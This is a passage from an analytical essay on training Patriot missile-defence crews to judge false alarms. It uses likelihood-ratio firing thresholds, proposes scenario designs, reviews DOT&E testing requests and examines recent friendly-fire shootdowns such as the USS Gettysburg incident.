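The Army's sample scoring card deducts 61 points for shooting a friendly aircraft and 30 for letting a missile through, which treats a wrong shot as about twice as bad as a missed missile. This weighting raises the threshold in the 2003 mix to about 9,300, well above the 1,000 that an alarm provides, but raises it only to about two in the even drill. A harsher penalty cannot make up for the even drill's near absence of false alarms, since the Army would have to deduct more than 30,000 points for a friendly aircraft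 to make a crew hesitate over an alarm.

No single threshold would suit every track. Crews in 2003 let some Iraqi missiles go because they were heading somewhere harmless, so missing those hardly mattered. A missile heading for a crowded camp could kill many people. A shot at a ghost track usually wastes an interceptor and harms nobody, unless the interceptor homes in on a nearby aircraft.

The base rate also differs between kinds of missile. Suppose planners had expected one Iraqi anti-radiation missile for every million friendly flights. Even if missing one were 100 times as bad as a wrong shot, the threshold for firing would be a likelihood ratio of 10,000, ten times what the alarm provides. On the same night, a crew could reasonably fire at a ballistic missile symbol and hold fire at an anti-radiation missile symbol. Training with one ratio of friendly to hostile tracks for all types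 of missile would hide this difference.

A good check can matter more than the exact costs. Suppose an operator calls up the track's speed and height, and the data looks right for 99% of real missiles but only 10% of mislabelled aircraft. If the data looks right, the combined likelihood ratio is

1,000 × (0.99 ÷ 0.10) = 9,900

and if it looks wrong, the ratio is

1,000 × (0.01 ÷ 0.90) ≈ 11

In the 2003 mix the thresholds were 4,560 and 46. The crew should fire in the first case and hold fire in the second, however it weighs firing wrongly against holding fire wrongly. The percentages are invented, and the check would help much less against a ghost that moves like a missile. But the example suggests that trainers should spend more time on checks than on making crews bolder or more cautious in general.

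### What each kind of practice can teach

Hawley and colleagues write that in this kind of job "the scenario is the curriculum", a phrase they borrow from other training researchers. They want course designers to choose the skill first and then write events that make trainees use it. Noticing a rare event takes different practice from judging an alarm or fighting off a raid, so crews need to train with several mixes of friendly and hostile tracks.

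In a **realistic watch**, a crew works a long shift with ordinary traffic and few or no alarms. It learns what returning friendly aircraft look like, which routes they use and how often their tracks drop out. Air traffic controllers pick up some of their knowledge this way. The US aviation authority told Hawley and colleagues that trainees who had spent time at a control centre before their formal training progressed faster and were less likely to fail. A Patriot crew could watch real peacetime traffic with no missiles on the launchers, although airliners behave differently from fighters returning from a strike.

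At 200 tracks an hour and one error in 1,000 tracks, a crew on a realistic watch would see a false alarm about every five hours and a real missile about every 23. Over 5,000 hours, the rule of thumb for entry-level expertise, it would see about 1,000 false alarms and 220 missiles. But no crew trains for nearly that long, and realistic watches in a course of normal length would give it too little feedback to improve. Laboratory experiments on visual search have also found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Long watches are therefore better for testing whether a crew stays alert than for teaching it to judge alarms.

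Trainers can compress a scenario by leaving out most of the uneventful traffic while keeping the same proportion of false alarms. The 50 alarms that would take 205 hours at the natural rate fit into five hours at ten an hour, and an instructor can discuss each one. Before the scenario, trainers would tell the crew which missiles the enemy owns, whether its aircraft are flying, and how often the software has mislabelled friendly aircraft. Hawley and colleagues cite John Lee and Katrina See, who argued in 2004 that people working with imperfect automation should learn how reliable it is, what causes its errors, and how the circumstances of use affect them.

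A crew may learn the proportion and stop judging the alarms. If it knows that 82% are false, it can hold fire every time and be right 82% of the time, but it will let every missile through. To prevent this, trainers can change the proportion and the briefing from one scenario to the next. They can also score crews on how serious their mistakes are instead of how many answers they get right. Even with these changes, a crew in a compressed scenario with an alarm every six minutes never has to stay alert through an uneventful night.

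Trainers can also add false missile tracks to an ordinary scenario without warning the crew. This is the most direct way to fill the gap that the British board found in crews' training. The false tracks need to include both aircraft mislabelled as missiles and ghost tracks, which have no real object behind them, because crews have to check for each differently.

The scenario should also respond to what the crew does, since waiting would probably have corrected the Tornado's label. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, three minutes passed between the Tornado's classification as a missile and its destruction, compared with the board's figure of one minute for the decision. In either case, a false symbol in training should last long enough for a check to be useful, and it should change if the real one would have changed, so that the crew doesn't learn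 that waiting achieves nothing.

Artificial tracks may have telltale signs. If every false missile looks slightly odd and every real one looks perfect, the crew learns to spot the trainer's fakes. Some real missiles in the scenario should therefore look odd too. Trainers also need recordings of actual false tracks. Hawley and colleagues describe research by Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe on organisations that run dangerous operations with few accidents, such as nuclear submarines. These organisations treat near misses as signs of a fault in the system and study them. A Patriot unit that did the same could turn each false track it met into a scenario for other units.

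Inserting false tracks on a battery on combat duty would be dangerous. In automatic mode, the system might fire at one, and crews might dismiss a real missile as another exercise.

Crews also need separate practice in relying on the computer during a large raid, when many missiles arrive together and commanders have decided beforehand how much freedom to give the automation. The Cove recommends matching the speed of engagement to the threat, which is a sensible way to divide the training. Seconds may matter in a raid, but a crew has time to wait when it sees a single anti-radiation missile symbol and the enemy has no aircraft in the air.

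Crews may carry the raid habit into quieter periods, as seems to have happened in 2003. Keeping the exercises apart helps only if crews learn when to switch between them. A raid scenario also needs friendly aircraft. In the invented raid with 100 friendly aircraft, an error rate of one in 1,000 would mislabel 0.1 aircraft on average. If crowding and interference raised the rate to one in 20, an average of five friendly aircraft would be labelled hostile along with the 50 real attackers. Only 9% of the alarms would then be false, and firing at all of them might still be the better choice under the rule. Crews cannot do much to protect friendly aircraft in that situation, so commanders have to keep those aircraft out of the way or make sure that their transponders work.

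### Friendly aircraft in tests

To choose realistic proportions of false alarms, the Army has to know how often the software mislabels friendly aircraft, and missile flight tests provide little of that information. DOT&E asked for more suitable tests soon after the war. In its 2004 entry on Patriot, *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System*, DOT&E wrote that it did not yet have enough data from Iraq to evaluate Patriot's combat performance fully. The data it had suggested a need for one or two more simulators that could feed targets into real equipment, and for tests in joint and coalition exercises. DOT&E was still requesting those exercise tests in 2013.

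In the 2005 edition of *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, DOT&E wanted the simulators to load a whole battalion with "tactically representative types and numbers of targets - including friendly aircraft". The simulators would also help with training and with confirming that faults had been fixed. The same entry describes five flight tests between November 2004 and November 2005 in which every target was a ballistic missile, so these tests did not check whether the system would mistake a friendly aircraft for one.

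DOT&E did not specify a ratio of friendly to hostile targets, and "representative" leaves open which war the test should represent. Evaluators could avoid part of that problem by measuring the software and the crew separately. They could first run 100,000 simulated friendly flights through the software without a crew. At 200 flights an hour, this would take 500 hours, or about three weeks of continuous running. If the software made one error in 1,000 flights, it would mislabel about 100 tracks. Evaluators could then put those tracks into compressed scenarios and count how many the crews caught. The two measurements together would give the combined error rate.

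This approach takes much less time than making crews sit through every flight, but it probably overstates how well they perform, since people who expect false alarms look harder for them. Evaluators would need to repeat some of the tracks during long watches. The simulation would also leave out any interference its designers did not know about.

Even a low error rate can be too high in heavy traffic. The one-in-1,000 error rate used here equals 99.9% reliability. An air traffic control manager told Hawley and colleagues that this level of reliability would mean several dozen noticeable incidents every working day.

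### Friendly fire under missile and drone attack

Iraq launched few missiles in 2003. Air defense crews in later wars have come under much heavier attack, which strengthens the case for firing quickly, but they have still shot down friendly aircraft. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025), an account of the Navy's investigation, reports that the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, had tried to attack US Navy ships more than 200 times in just over a year by December 2024. Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two SM-2 surface-to-air missiles at two Navy F/A-18s near the carrier Harry S. Truman. One missile brought down an aircraft, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The crew of the lost aircraft had been looking for an attack drone and at first thought the ship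 was firing at the drone.

The Gettysburg had arrived in the area three days earlier. Its crew tagged the F/A-18s as "unknown" and believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, so the base rate they would have used in the firing rule was wrong. If a crew thinks that nine out of ten remaining tracks are hostile, and weights firing on a friendly aircraft and failing to fire on a hostile one equally, the threshold is only 0.11, and the crew will fire on evidence that points towards a friendly aircraft. The data link between the ships and aircraft had also failed for about three hours that evening, and IFF had been faulty for weeks, yet the crew expected both to work. The crew could not have learned from training on a fixed ratio how many aircraft were still in the air.

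In a summary quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, the Navy blamed too few chances for the cruiser to train with the rest of the group, a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the ship, and poor cohesion across the group. Marine Corps Times reports that the Gettysburg and the Truman spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart. One official complained that their joint exercise had lasted only two days, which left no time to try a different approach when something did not work. These findings support practice with the aircraft a crew will be protecting. Neither account describes the mix of friendly and hostile tracks in the ship's earlier training, so the findings are not evidence for or against any particular mix.

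The loss of three US F-15Es over Kuwait on 2 March 2026 is weaker evidence about ground crews, because a fighter, rather than a ground crew, may have shot them down. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), the first official announcement, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time. Two days later, The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report in which an unnamed US official blamed one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter. Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) also names a Kuwaiti F/A-18.

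Both versions could be true, because fighters are part of a country's air defences. But the October update of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) records only friendly fire and does not identify the shooter. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet responsible for shooting down three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* notes that Kuwaiti F/A-18s were in the area defending against drones. If one of them fired, the pilot was looking for hostile aircraft in airspace that also contained friendly ones, much as the Gettysburg's crew was.

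Two F-16 losses are even less relevant to Patriot training. On 4 December 2026, a US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to the preliminary finding in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). No ground battery was involved. Ukraine also lost an F-16 in August 2024. DefenseMirror's *Kuwaiti Air Defense Shoots Down Three U.S. F-15E Jets in "Friendly Fire"* links to a headline about a Ukrainian investigation of an F-16 lost to friendly fire, but the cause and any weapon involved remain unconfirmed, so the loss should not count as a Patriot mistake.

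The war with Iran also gives a better idea of how much damage a missile or drone can do if it gets through. The Congressional Research Service lists press reports that one Iranian attack damaged five tanker aircraft on the ground in Saudi Arabia, and that a strike in Jordan in September lightly damaged eight F-15s and severely damaged an A-10. One attack can therefore damage more aircraft than a wrong shot usually would, which is a reason for a lower firing threshold when defending a crowded airfield. The reports do not show that a crew could have stopped these attacks by firing sooner, since the defenders may have fired and missed.

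These cases suggest extending the usual raid scenario. It could begin with ordinary traffic, then add missiles and drones with friendly fighters chasing them, and include a data link failure partway through. It should continue after the last attacker has gone, while friendly aircraft return to base. With the 2003 mix, the equal-cost threshold would start at about 4,560, fall to about two during the raid and rise again afterwards. The crew would have to keep its own count of friendly aircraft still in the air, and trainers could score whether the crew resumed checking tracks after the attack.
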